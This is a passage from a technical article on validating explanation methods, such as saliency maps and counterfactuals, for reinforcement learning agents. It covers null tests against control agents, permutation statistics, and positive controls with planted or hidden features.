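Suppose a driving agent brakes behind a stopped car, expecting to lose 1 point of progress and avoid 4 points of collision penalty, so the shares are 20% for progress and 80% for collisions. A control that can't see the car might expect to lose the same 1 point but avoid only 0.25, the average benefit of braking, which reverses the shares. Shares of Q itself would hide much of this difference, because a blind agent can still learn the average return from each component.

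### Scaling and multiplying by the input

Software for drawing saliency maps often divides each map by its own largest score so that the colours use the full range. If the largest score is 0.5 for the real agent and 0.001 for the control, both become 1. The control's map then shows bright highlights even though nothing in the frame has much effect on the control agent's output.

Rank correlation and percentage profiles have the same defect, since multiplying every score by a positive constant changes neither. The tester should keep the raw scores and report their overall size separately from their pattern. Action probabilities are easier to compare in size than Q-values, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 for every agent.

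The other pitfall is the one seen with the MNIST digits, where multiplying by the input redraws it. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect for integrated gradients, whose standard form is

(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) · ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 to 1 along the path from the blank image x₀ to the input x. The first factor doesn't depend on the network. When they randomised an image classifier's weights and left this factor out, the structural similarity between the original and randomised maps was only about half as high. Rank correlation was near zero with or without the factor, so a tester who used it alone would have missed the problem.

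Kokhlikyan and colleagues also trained a network on MNIST digits with random labels. Its maps still traced the digit when they included the factor, but looked random without it. The factor made little difference in a text classifier, because the researchers summed the scores of the many numbers representing each word, and positive and negative scores tended to cancel. Summing signed scores over a ball's pixels could similarly reduce the factor's effect on an agent's map, but it could also cancel real contributions. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the factor, which takes almost no extra work here because the agents are already trained.

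### How similar are two real agents?

Suppose that the maps of a real agent and a control have a similarity of 0.3. If two real agents trained from different seeds have a similarity of 0.8, the control is clearly different. If the real agents also score 0.3 with each other, the test has found nothing. Dembinsky and colleagues note that few evaluation measures come with a threshold for what counts as good, so the tester has to obtain the reference from the same experiment. The result to report is

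D = S(real, real) − S(real, control),

where S is the average similarity over all pairs of different agents of the kinds named.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the sources of variation between agents trained by the same algorithm to nature and nurture. Nurture is the data each agent happens to see, which depends on chance events in the environment and on the agent's own actions. The paper likens this variation to that among rats learning a water maze, which also differ a great deal, and advises caution about dropping outliers. A real agent whose map is unlike the others should therefore stay in the comparison.

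Two agents may also have learned different policies. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that agents initially inclined towards different actions developed different internal features, and concludes that agreement between seeds can depend on the policies the runs reach. Agreement can also depend on the task. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, the maps for one robot arm differed between all the models, while those for the other arm were more alike and mostly highlighted the target. Those models differed in how they were trained and what they could sense, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much a reference might vary between tasks.

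Beylier and colleagues provide the closest published example of a real–real reference. They trained agents with four algorithms, ten agents for each, on four Atari games. For each game, they ranked the distances between all pairs of attention profiles and calculated

R = (mean rank of pairs from different groups − mean rank of pairs from the same group) / (M/2),

where M is the number of pairs. R is 0 if the groups don't differ and 1 if every pair within a group is closer than every pair across groups. It ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. In Breakout, two of the algorithms produced agents that placed about 60% of their attention on the bricks, against about 20% for the other two, although three of the four algorithms reached similar scores. The real agents that supply the reference therefore need to share one algorithm, and the controls need to use it too.

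The same researchers built two versions of Pong with two balls that looked the same but had different rewards. Hitting the second ball with the paddle earned a reward in only one version. Agents trained without that reward attended mostly to the first ball, and agents trained with it attended mostly to the second. With 50 agents per version, R was 0.97. Edges and brightness were the same for both groups, so they can't explain the difference. The result shows that real agents can be consistent enough for a difference in training to stand out clearly, but it isn't a null test, because both groups learned from informative observations.

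A null test should change this approach by leaving out the pairs of controls, as D does. R pools all pairs within groups, so low similarity among the controls would lower R even if the real agents were nearly identical. The controls may have little in common with each other, especially if their maps largely reflect their random initial weights.

### The Dead Salmons test

The remaining question is whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a general procedure. The tester chooses a statistic T that expresses the finding, computes it for the real system, and computes it again for B null systems using exactly the same method. The p-value is

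p = (1 + #{T_null ≥ T_obs}) / (B + 1),

where #{…} counts the null systems that do at least as well as the real one. If the real system is no different from the null systems, the chance of getting a p-value of α or less is at most α. This holds for any B, but p can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 null systems and 0.0099 for 100.

If the claim is that a Pong agent attends to the ball, T could be the share of the map's total score that falls on the ball. Suppose this share is 0.42 for the real agent. If all 19 controls have lower shares, p = 1/20 = 0.05. If one control has a share of 0.45 and the other 18 have shares below 0.42, p = 2/20 = 0.10.

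For feature attributions, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests another statistic, the correlation between the attribution scores and the measured effects of interventions. This is a poor choice for comparing real agents with controls, because an accurate method is accurate on controls too. The correlation can then be equally high for both, which gives a large p-value.

The paper's film-review demonstration used BERT as the randomised language model. Besides training the probe, the researchers tested whether the reviews' sentiment correlated with each of many summary measures of the activations. Some of these correlations were nominally significant at the 5% level because, as with the salmon's apparent responses, running many tests produces some false positives by chance.

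The full procedure compared sentiment probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 randomised copies, using 1,000 sentences to train the probes. At every layer, the probes on the trained model did far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from the probes on random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers of the trained model beat those on the random copies. Much of the information was already in the numbers that represent each word, and it survived a pass through random layers.

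A third experiment probed a different model, Pythia-160m, for the latitude and longitude of named places. The control kept the trained word representations and randomised only the layers above them. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers were clearly better than this baseline, so this test did detect something the layers had learned. A control that keeps part of the real system can therefore show where the information comes from.

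### Why the training run is the unit

Randomising a copy of a network takes very little compute, whereas each control agent requires a full training run. All frames from one agent share the same weights, so even a thousand frames from one real agent and one control can't show whether another training run would give the same result. Huber and colleagues used many frames from one agent per game, which suits a question about those particular agents.

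The standard error of the average score for a group shows the problem. With n agents and m frames from each, it is

√(σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)),

where σ_b is the standard deviation between agents and σ_w the standard deviation between frames of one agent. More frames reduce only the second term. Take σ_b = 0.1, σ_w = 0.3, one agent and 1,000 independent frames. The standard error is about 0.1. A tester who ignored the variation between agents would calculate 0.3/√1,000 ≈ 0.0095, which is about ten times too small.

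*Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies that can decline to act, using two reward objectives with three seeds each, and measured how strongly each policy's behaviour depended on the factor under study. Every run differed significantly from its own perturbed controls. The effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for one objective, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 for the other. A researcher who had run only the second seed of the first objective would have reported a significant effect in the wrong direction. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the objectives.

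The tester should therefore average over frames first, so that each agent contributes one map score or profile. A permutation test can then compare the agents without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. It reassigns the labels "real" and "control" in every possible way and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the true one, that give a statistic at least as large as the true labelling does. Five real agents and five controls allow 252 labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/252.

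| Real agents | Controls | Training runs | Possible labellings | Smallest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 184,756 | 0.000005 |

Using a single real agent is inefficient because it requires 19 controls to reach p = 0.05 and leaves no second real agent to supply the reference. Three real and three control agents can reach the same p-value with six runs, but only if the true labelling gives the largest statistic of all 20 labellings, so one unusual agent can spoil the result. With five of each, p stays at or below 0.05 as long as no more than 12 labellings, including the true one, give a statistic at least as large as the true labelling's. Five of each is a reasonable minimum where training that many agents is feasible.

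These values are for a statistic with a direction, such as the real agents' average score for the ball minus the controls'. R has no direction, because exchanging the two groups' labels leaves it unchanged. With five agents in each group, its smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. Beylier and colleagues sampled 99 random permutations rather than listing them all, so the lowest p-value they could have obtained was 0.01, which they report for every comparison. What a significant difference establishes depends on the kind of control.

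### A parallel from data analysis

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for AI systems that analyse data, but it tests an agent's conclusions about a dataset, not explanations of the agent. The agent, OpenAI's Codex, received a dataset with a yes-or-no question and answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). For the null, the researchers shuffled each column of the data independently, which destroys any relationship between the columns. They ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times on shuffled data, with small changes that should not affect the answer, such as renaming columns or adding irrelevant ones.

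Their first check, the Yes check, asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The second, the Overlap check, measures how much the two distributions of answers have in common:

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_null(x)) dx.

This is 0 if the distributions are completely separate and 1 if they are identical, and the researchers required a value below 0.2.

Of 11 datasets, five passed both the Yes check and the Overlap check, and five failed both. The remaining dataset, on California schools, passed the Yes check with an average answer of 55.8 but failed the Overlap check with an overlap of 0.28. A mortgage dataset passed both checks with a lower average, 53.5, and an overlap of 0.10, so the schools result would have looked stronger on the average alone. Individual runs were even less reliable than the average, since at least one of the 100 runs for every dataset gave an affirmative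 answer.

The results also depended on the choice of null. When Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the shuffled data with data containing a very weak relationship, the mortgage dataset and one other no longer passed.

A tester can ask the same two questions about saliency maps. If the maps of five real Pong agents all highlight the ball, the agents pass the equivalent of the Yes check. But if the control agents' maps highlight the ball just as much, the overlap is high, and the real agents' consistency is not evidence that they learned to use the ball.

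### Scoring the T-maze

One can work out the correct scores for the T-maze by hand. In the balanced version, when the cue is on the left and the decoy is on the right, the real agent turns left, and its value for that turn is 1. Removing the cue means averaging the value over both cue positions. Turning left is worth 1 with the cue on the left and 0 with it on the right, so the average is 0.5 and the cue's score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Averaging over the decoy's positions doesn't change the value, so the decoy's score is 0.

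An ideal noise-trained control assigns a left turn a value of 0.5 for every input, so both lamps score 0. The table adds a second explainer that scores each lamp by its brightness, without using the network.

| Explainer | Agent | Cue | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging out the lamp | Real | 0.5 | 0 |
| Averaging out the lamp | Noise-trained | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | Real | 1 | 1 |
| Brightness | Noise-trained | 1 | 1 |

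With five real and five control agents, the tester can use the difference in average cue score between the two groups as the test statistic. For the first explainer the difference is 0.5, and none of the other 251 ways to label the agents gives a difference that large, so p = 1/252. For the brightness explainer the difference is 0 under every labelling, so p = 1.

The first explainer averages the agent's outputs over the two positions of the lamp. It does not average the inputs by setting both cue numbers to 0.5, because the agent has never received such an input and its response may be arbitrary. Each lamp's two numbers also have to count as a single feature. They always differ, so each determines the other, and removing only one takes away no information.

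Shapley values give the same scores here. The value is 0.5 without the cue and 1 with it, whether or not the decoy is known, so the cue receives 0.5 whichever feature is added first. The decoy receives 0 because Shapley values give zero to any feature that adds nothing to any combination of the others, a property that Beechey and colleagues call nullity.

A control trained for a limited time won't be ideal. Suppose its scores are 0.002 for the cue and 0.001 for the decoy. Dividing both by the larger score gives 1 and 0.5, compared with 1 and 0 for the real agent. The cue now looks equally important to both agents, and a tester who looked only at the cue would conclude that the explainer had failed.

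The control with the fixed recoding learns to turn left when the first and third numbers match. If the tester moves the cue lamp in the maze and lets the wrapper recode the result, the scores are again 0.5 for the cue and 0 for the decoy, so this control depends on the same part of the state as the real agent. If the tester instead averages out parts of the recoded observation, each pair of numbers scores 0.5, because neither pair is useful without the other. Shapley values split the credit, giving each pair 0.25. For the real agent, both methods give 0.5 to the first pair and 0 to the second. A comparison with this control therefore detects a difference only if the explanation concerns the numbers the agent receives.

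## What a pass or a fail establishes

An explanation method passes a null test if its explanations of a real agent and a control agent differ more than its explanations of two real agents do, and fails otherwise.

A fail shows that the method's output, on these states and by this measure, did not reflect a change in training that should have mattered. A tester can conclude that the method is wrong only if correct explanations of the two kinds of agent differ on these states and the measure can detect the difference. If both conditions hold, the method has explained at least one of the agents wrongly. It may still have explained the real agent correctly, but its output is no evidence of what that agent learned.

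A pass shows only that the explanation method's output tracked some difference between the real and control agents. These agents differ in the information they use, but also in how well they play, how large their weights are and which inputs they have seen before. A pass alone doesn't show which of these differences the method responded to.

### Four possible results

The meaning of a result also depends on whether the agents choose different actions on the common set of states.

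| | Explanations differ | Explanations are alike |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour differs | A pass. The method responds to something that separates the agents, though perhaps only to skill. | A fail. The method ignores what the agents learned, or the states leave little else to highlight. |
| Behaviour is alike | Formally a pass, but hard to interpret. The agents may follow different rules that lead to the same actions, or they may differ only in the size of their outputs. | Formally a fail, but perhaps a correct result. The agents may have learned the same thing, or neither may use its observations. |

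Agents that behave identically can have different explanations, as Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) show in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They trained 100 networks, differing only in their random seeds, to imitate an optimal policy for a small taxi game in which a taxi must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Using a model checker, which computes every state a policy can reach and the probability of reaching it, they found that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always finished the five jobs. They then ranked the ten features of the state by the size of their gradients. They list 21 policies that share their ranking with at least one other, and even among these there are nine different rankings. The fuel level, for example, comes second in some and third in others.

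These differences may well be real. The model checker compared the policies only on states they can reach, whereas the rankings covered all the states in the training data, including some that the policies never reach. The policies may act differently in those states. A tester therefore can't dismiss a difference between explanations as noise just because the agents chose the same actions in the states they can reach.

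### From a fail to an invalid method

Yona and Greenfeld's *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* treats the weight-randomisation test as a causal question about whether replacing a trained model with a random one changes the map. The paper points out that the task determines both what the model learns and which images the tester examines. If every image contains a single centred object, the trained network's map may resemble the random network's and still be right.

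Their remedy is to average over the tasks that an image could have come from:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

Here S(x; M) is the map of image x for model M, Mₜ is a model trained on task t, and M′ is a random model. The original test is the special case where the natural task is the only task.

One added task uses MNIST digits, half of which have their bottom half removed, and the network has to tell the whole digits from the cut ones. A whole digit could come from this task or from the ordinary one. If the two tasks are equally likely beforehand, a whole digit has a 1/3 probability of coming from the new task and a 2/3 probability of coming from the ordinary one, because only half of the new task's digits are whole. With guided backpropagation, the trained and random maps of a whole digit are nearly the same for the ordinary task but clearly different for the new one, so the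 average difference across the two tasks is not zero.

The researchers also built tasks with several objects. In one pair of tasks, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. In another task, each picture combined photographs from two groups of ImageNet classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. The maps for a network trained on these pairs highlighted just the espresso, while the maps for a random network highlighted both halves. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave accurate maps in both cases, although guided backpropagation had failed the original tests.

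This evidence consists of example maps, but they change enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. On ordinary digits, though, the method's map still looks much the same with random weights, so it can't show what a classifier learned. A fail is therefore a reason not to rely on a method for the task tested. It supports a general verdict against the method only if the method also fails on tasks where the correct maps would clearly differ.

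Many games have the same problem as MNIST. Suppose the objects in a Pong frame cover 5% of the pixels, and two unrelated maps each highlight a random half of the object pixels. On average, the maps share half their highlighted pixels. If each map instead highlighted the same number of pixels at random across the whole frame, they would share only 2.5% of them.

A control agent may also respond to the ball. If it trained on borrowed frames, moving towards the displayed ball may not have reduced its reward, just as following a displayed cue doesn't reduce reward in the balanced T-maze. A correct map of such an agent highlights the ball, so a method that produces one will seem to fail. A game with several moving objects, only some of which matter, makes a better test. The version of Pong with two identical balls that Beylier and colleagues built is the closest equivalent to the espresso and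 baboon example.

The result can also depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each on three detectors, networks that draw a box around each object in a photograph and name it. The researchers randomised the weights and scored the resulting maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether they looked like the output of an edge detector. The maximum score is 7, and a higher score means the map was more sensitive to the weights.

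| Detector | Guided backpropagation, plain and smoothed | Integrated gradients, plain and smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided backpropagation got both the best and the worst score in the study, depending on the detector. This is partly because it differs from a plain gradient only at ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. In Faster R-CNN, the randomised maps had a checkerboard pattern that moved across the picture, but its regular texture kept the structural similarity high.

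These scores come from only 15 photographs. The researchers also conclude in one place that every method passed the weight test and in another that Faster R-CNN failed it. This can easily happen when no threshold is fixed in advance. Even so, the study gives reason not to assume that a result for one kind of agent holds for another. For example, a method that fails on an Atari agent with ReLU units may pass on an agent with a different activation function.

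### From a pass to a valid method

Binder and colleagues showed that an explainer that ignores the network and returns fresh random scores does extremely well on the original weight test, because the similarity measure is lowest for unrelated noise. Such an explainer can be detected by comparing real agents with each other. Its maps of two real agents are no more similar than its maps of a real agent and a control, so D, the difference between the two similarities, is about zero.

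A stability check catches it too. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, score explanations by

1 / (1 + Δ),

where Δ is the average change in the explanation after a small disturbance, such as slight noise in the input. On recordings of brain activity, random scores had a Δ of about 7.07 under input noise, which gives an index of 0.12. But an explainer that always returns the same scores gets a perfect 1, although it is useless. The constant explainer would fail any null test, so a tester who runs both checks can reject both of these explainers.

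Other bad explainers pass both. In the balanced T-maze, let v be the value that an agent assigns to the turn it chooses, and suppose an explainer gives the decoy lamp a score of v − 0.5 and the cue lamp a score of 0. For the real agent v is 1, so the decoy scores 0.5. For an ideal noise-trained control v is 0.5, so both lamps score 0. If the test statistic is the total score, the two groups differ by 0.5, and with five agents in each group p = 1/252. The correct explainer gets the same result. The bad explainer's total differs between the groups only because the real agents expect more reward, and it assigns that difference to a lamp they ignore. Using the cue's score as the statistic would expose the error, but in a larger environment the tester may not know which feature to choose.

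The size of the weights can have a similar effect. If every weight in a Q-network with five layers of weights, ReLU units and no bias terms is multiplied by 1.5, its outputs and input gradients grow by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, but the action with the highest value stays the same. A method that responded only to this difference in scale would distinguish two agents that play identically. Controls trained on noise may also give different results because the test input is unfamiliar to them. Borrowed frames and controls matched on return make some of these alternatives less likely, but the tester can't list every difference between two trained networks.

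*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) introduces a method designed with the tests in mind. The method computes a gradient-times-input map for every label. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the scores in each map add up to the network's output for that label, so each score can be treated as one pixel's contribution to the output. The final map for a chosen label keeps a pixel's score if it is positive and higher than that pixel's score for every other label, or negative and lower than that pixel's score for every other label. All other pixels are set to zero.

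For an ImageNet photograph of a bird, the competitive map went almost blank whichever layer of the network was randomised. Competition also removed the digit from the map of a network trained on shuffled MNIST labels.

The blank map is largely a matter of counting. With random gradients no label has an advantage, and Gupta and Arora estimate that a pixel survives with probability 1/k when there are k labels. If one counts both ways of winning a pixel, and assumes independent scores that are equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability is

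2(1 − 2⁻ᵏ) / k.

The method would keep 0.2% of the pixels in a random model's map with the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, but 47% for a random agent with four actions. It could therefore do much worse on the null test for such an agent, even if its explanations of trained agents were just as good.

Competition may not preserve the maps of Q-networks as well as it preserves those of trained classifiers. Gupta and Arora think it works for trained classifiers partly because the output for the chosen label is well above the others, often two to four times as high. In a Q-network, the values of all the actions may be close together. Their total votes are then almost equal, and small differences may decide which action wins a pixel.

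Passing shows that the competitive map depends on the learned weights, but not that the surviving pixels are the ones the network used. Gupta and Arora suggest only that competition may improve the map, and they call for checks that disrupt the network less.

### How far a result should move the odds

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a pass or a fail changes the odds that a method is valid. Suppose that 95% of valid methods and 80% of invalid ones pass. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. A pass then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and a fail multiplies them by 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. The table keeps the 95% and varies the share of invalid methods that pass. Its last two columns assume even odds before the test.

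| Invalid methods that pass | Factor for a pass | Factor for a fail | Chance of validity after a pass | Chance of validity after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.19 | 0.25 | 54% | 20% |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.10 | 66% | 9% |
| 20% | 4.75 | 0.06 | 83% | 6% |

A pass is much stronger evidence when the test is hard for invalid methods to pass. Repeating an easy test doesn't provide equally strong evidence. Three independent passes at the first rate would multiply the odds by 1.67, but the passes are unlikely to be independent, because a method that responds to skill will do so every time.

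A fail is strong evidence against a method only if valid methods rarely fail. In a game with few objects, perhaps 60% of valid methods and 50% of invalid ones pass. A fail then multiplies the odds that a method is valid by 0.8, which is little reason to discard it.

Defenders of null tests accept that a pass proves little. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, treats sensitivity to the model's weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) likewise concludes that researchers should not rely on a metric for judging descriptions of single neurons if it fails similar checks, but that a metric that passes may still be poor. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the objections of Binder and colleagues and runs the weight test anyway, as a complement to its other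 evaluations.

Supporters of the tests argue that even a coarse filter is worth having if it takes little compute. Suppose that 100 methods, half of them valid, take the test at the first set of rates. It removes ten invalid methods and two or three valid ones. The gain is modest, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several null tests need no more than a single pass through the network. The argument is weaker for control agents, since each one needs its own training run. It makes sense to run the weight test first and train controls only for the methods that pass.

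### Claims beyond the reach of a null test

Even a clear result on a hard test doesn't establish whether a particular explanation is right, because the test averages over many states, and a method can be good on average but wrong on the frame someone cares about. Suppose the maps of two real agents have a similarity of 0.8. On 90% of frames the method works, and the maps of a real and a control agent have a similarity of 0.2. On the other 10%, the method only traces the objects, and that similarity rises to 0.8. It then averages 0.26, so D is 0.8 − 0.26 = 0.54 instead of 0.60. The method passes easily, even though one map in ten is worthless. If the method fails on unusual frames, those may be the ones people want explained after an accident.

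A pass also doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the statistical term non-identifiability for cases where the evidence isn't enough to single out one explanation, and illustrates it with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two hidden units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals X. If someone looking for the part of the network that produces the output switches off either unit, the output still equals X, so each unit alone seems to be a complete explanation. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are equally small and swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

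A null test can't distinguish between them either. If the units in a random network are unrelated to X, neither unit alone will reproduce X there, so both explanations beat the null by the same margin. A Pong agent with two units that both track the ball would pose the same problem. In the example, an intervention separates the two explanations. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the real network output 1, but the explanation that keeps only B predicts 0. The correct account includes both units. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits until they find interventions that do.

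People can also misread an accurate explanation. When a map highlights the ball, the score means only that blurring the ball changes the agent's output, but a viewer may think the agent predicts where the ball will go and moves to meet it. In Gross and colleagues' taxi experiment, the top feature for every listed policy is a flag called "done", which presumably marks the end of a run. It would be odd to conclude that the taxi steers by this flag. The gradient measures how strongly the output would respond if the flag changed, even if it never changes while the taxi is driving. Comparing the ranking with a control's would not correct this misreading, because the mistake is about what a gradient means.

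A null test doesn't show that an explanation captures what an agent aims at in the long run. Two agents can make the same choices for the same apparent reasons in every state the tester examines, then behave differently when the task changes. Gross and colleagues gave more jobs to five of the taxi policies that had behaved identically over five jobs. With seven jobs, their chances of finishing were 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. The policies had different feature rankings, but Gross and colleagues leave for future work how such differences relate to particular changes in the task. A null test against blind controls wouldn't help predict these results, because it checks only whether an explanation reflects the use of observations, and all five policies may use theirs.

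## Adding known answers and interventions

A null test can't reject every bad explainer. In the T-maze, an explainer that credited the decoy lamp passed as easily as a correct one, because its scores also differed between real agents and controls. To catch that mistake, the tester has to know which lamp the agent uses. In a positive control, the tester has this knowledge from building the agent to depend, or not to depend, on a particular feature, and can check whether the explainer reports that correctly.

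A positive control needs a smaller change than fully corrupting the observations. The tester alters a few pixels or a single object and leaves the rest of the frame, the dynamics and the rewards unchanged.

### Agents with hints on the screen

Greydanus and colleagues built agents of this kind for three Atari games. They added a few hint pixels to the top of each frame, which encoded the action that a strong expert agent was most likely to choose. One group of agents learned to predict the expert's choices from these frames. A control group trained in the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games.

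The random hints are uninformative, but they are confined to one strip of the screen, so the controls can still see the game and play well. A lack of skill therefore can't explain the difference between the maps. A method that highlighted any conspicuous mark would have highlighted the hint pixels for both groups.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The agents learned by imitating an expert, so the result may not carry over to agents that learn from reward. The researchers also inferred from the training design that one group used the hints. They could have confirmed this by showing the hint for a wrong action and checking whether the agent followed it.

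Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one with true hints and one with random hints. From the videos alone, 48.4% thought the agent with true hints had the more robust strategy, and 35.5% chose the agent with random hints. After the students watched the same videos with saliency maps, the figures were 25.8% and 58.1%. No group watched the plain videos twice, so a second viewing may account for part of the change.

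### An agent that cannot see its own ship

The tester can also remove a feature. Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, did this with Space Invaders, where the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at approaching aliens and shelters under barriers. They wanted a flawed agent that people could not recognise from its play, and most of their attempts failed:

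- With half the screen blocked, the agent played only in the visible half.
- Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent eventually learned where they were.
- Hiding the bullets made the agent spend most of the game under the barriers.
- With the aliens hidden, the researchers could not train an agent that played well.

Hiding the ship finally worked. The agent needed 160 million game steps of training, but its average score almost equalled that of a normal agent. The failed attempt with the barriers shows a risk in building positive controls, because an agent can keep using an object it can't see if the object is always in the same place.

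The method under test explains an action by producing an altered frame in which the agent would have chosen a different action. It searches the agent's internal representation for a nearby point that leads to the other action, and a generative network generates a matching frame. For the flawed agent, the ship didn't move in any of these frames. This is the right answer, since moving the ship can't affect an agent that doesn't see it.

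Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning watched both agents play and tried to say which one was flawed and what it couldn't see. They then studied ten explanations of each agent and answered again. Half saw the generated frames. The other half saw a simpler baseline, which was the most similar frame, out of 25 million stored ones, where the agent had taken a different action.

| Explanation | Identified the flawed agent, before and after | Named the flaw, before and after |
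|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57%, then 90% | 0%, then 60% |
| Nearest stored frames | 63%, then 47% | 0%, then 17% |

Guessing both answers would succeed 12.5% of the time. The stored frames were real, but they often differed from the original in many ways at once, and in some the ship had moved, which hid the flaw. Olson and colleagues conclude that a bad explanation is worse than none. Their data are only weak evidence for this, because the fall from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

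Part of the difference between the two agents' explanations may come from a setting of the explanation method. The researchers set it to 50 for most agents but to 100 for the flawed agent, so that its altered frames would show visible changes.

A masked object is also a poor test of a saliency map. If the strip where the ship moves is plain black in the agent's input, a blurring method gives it a score of zero for any network. A better test keeps a ship on the screen but draws it where it was in another episode. A method that merely highlights objects will still highlight this ship, even though it is of no use to the agent.

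### Overfitting to observations

Sometimes an environment already contains a misleading feature. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that learn to rely on parts of the observation that do not affect the dynamics. Its example is Sonic the Hedgehog, where the agent earns reward by moving right through a level. Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, made with the method of Greydanus and colleagues, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and other background objects. All of these change as the character advances, so they indicate how far it has got in a level the agent was trained on.

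The researchers also trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the same training reward of 5,000. When they instead covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs.

These results show that the scoreboard is enough to play the training levels and that access to it harms play on other levels. But both experiments required new agents, so establishing that the agent in the saliency map used the scoreboard would mean changing the timer while that agent was playing.

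Song and colleagues also analyse a linear version of the problem, which happens to supply positive controls with exact answers. The observation has two parts, W_c s and W_θ s. The matrix W_c is the same in every level, while W_θ is different in each. Both preserve the state completely, so W_cᵀW_c s = s and W_θᵀW_θ s = s. If the best action in state s is Ps, then for any number α the policy

a = αP W_cᵀ(W_c s) + (1 − α)P W_θᵀ(W_θ s) = Ps

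is optimal in the training level. With α = 1 the agent uses only the part that stays the same, and with α = 0 only the part that changes. All these agents act identically until they enter a new level, where any reliance on the second part leads to mistakes.

A tester can write such weights by hand and check whether an explanation method shifts credit between the two parts as α changes. This test is harder than one in which the agent either uses a feature or doesn't. But the policies are linear, so passing is only a minimum requirement for a method meant for deep networks.

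### How to build a positive control

The following procedure combines the strengths of these experiments:

1. Choose a feature and train two groups of agents. For one group the feature carries useful information. For the other it looks the same but comes from a different episode or is random.
2. Keep everything else equal, as in a null test, and check that both groups earn similar returns.
3. Change only the feature in a set of saved states and record how each agent's action probabilities change.
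4. Discard or relabel any agent that doesn't behave as intended.
5. Apply the explanation method to every agent and calculate the share of the total score that falls on the feature.
6. Compare the groups with the permutation test, treating each training run as one data point.

For step 3, a convenient measure of how much an agent relies on the feature is

U = ½ Σₐ |π(a|o) − π(a|o′)|, averaged over the saved states,

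where o′ is the observation o with the feature changed. U is 0 if the change never affects the action probabilities and 1 if it always replaces one certain action with another. Suppose that U averages 0.80 for agents with true hints and 0.02 for agents with random ones. A method that puts 60% of its score on the hint pixels for the first group and 3% for the second has found the right answer. A method that puts 30% there for both has not, however sensible its maps look.

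Returns can't replace this measurement, because an agent may rely on a feature without losing any reward. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes this problem in agents that answer questions using tools such as a search engine. An irrelevant cue in the question may prompt the agent to run a search it doesn't need, after which it ignores the result and answers correctly. The paper therefore compares the agent's choice of tools on two versions of each question, one with the cue and one without.

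The planted feature shouldn't be too conspicuous. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that artificial structures that stand out from their surroundings, such as lesions added to medical images, may make explanation methods look better than they are. It suggests that Atari games, with their plain backgrounds, have the same problem. A control group that sees an equally visible but useless feature reveals whether a method responds to visibility alone. Repeating the test with a feature that blends into the background would show whether the method can also find fainter ones.

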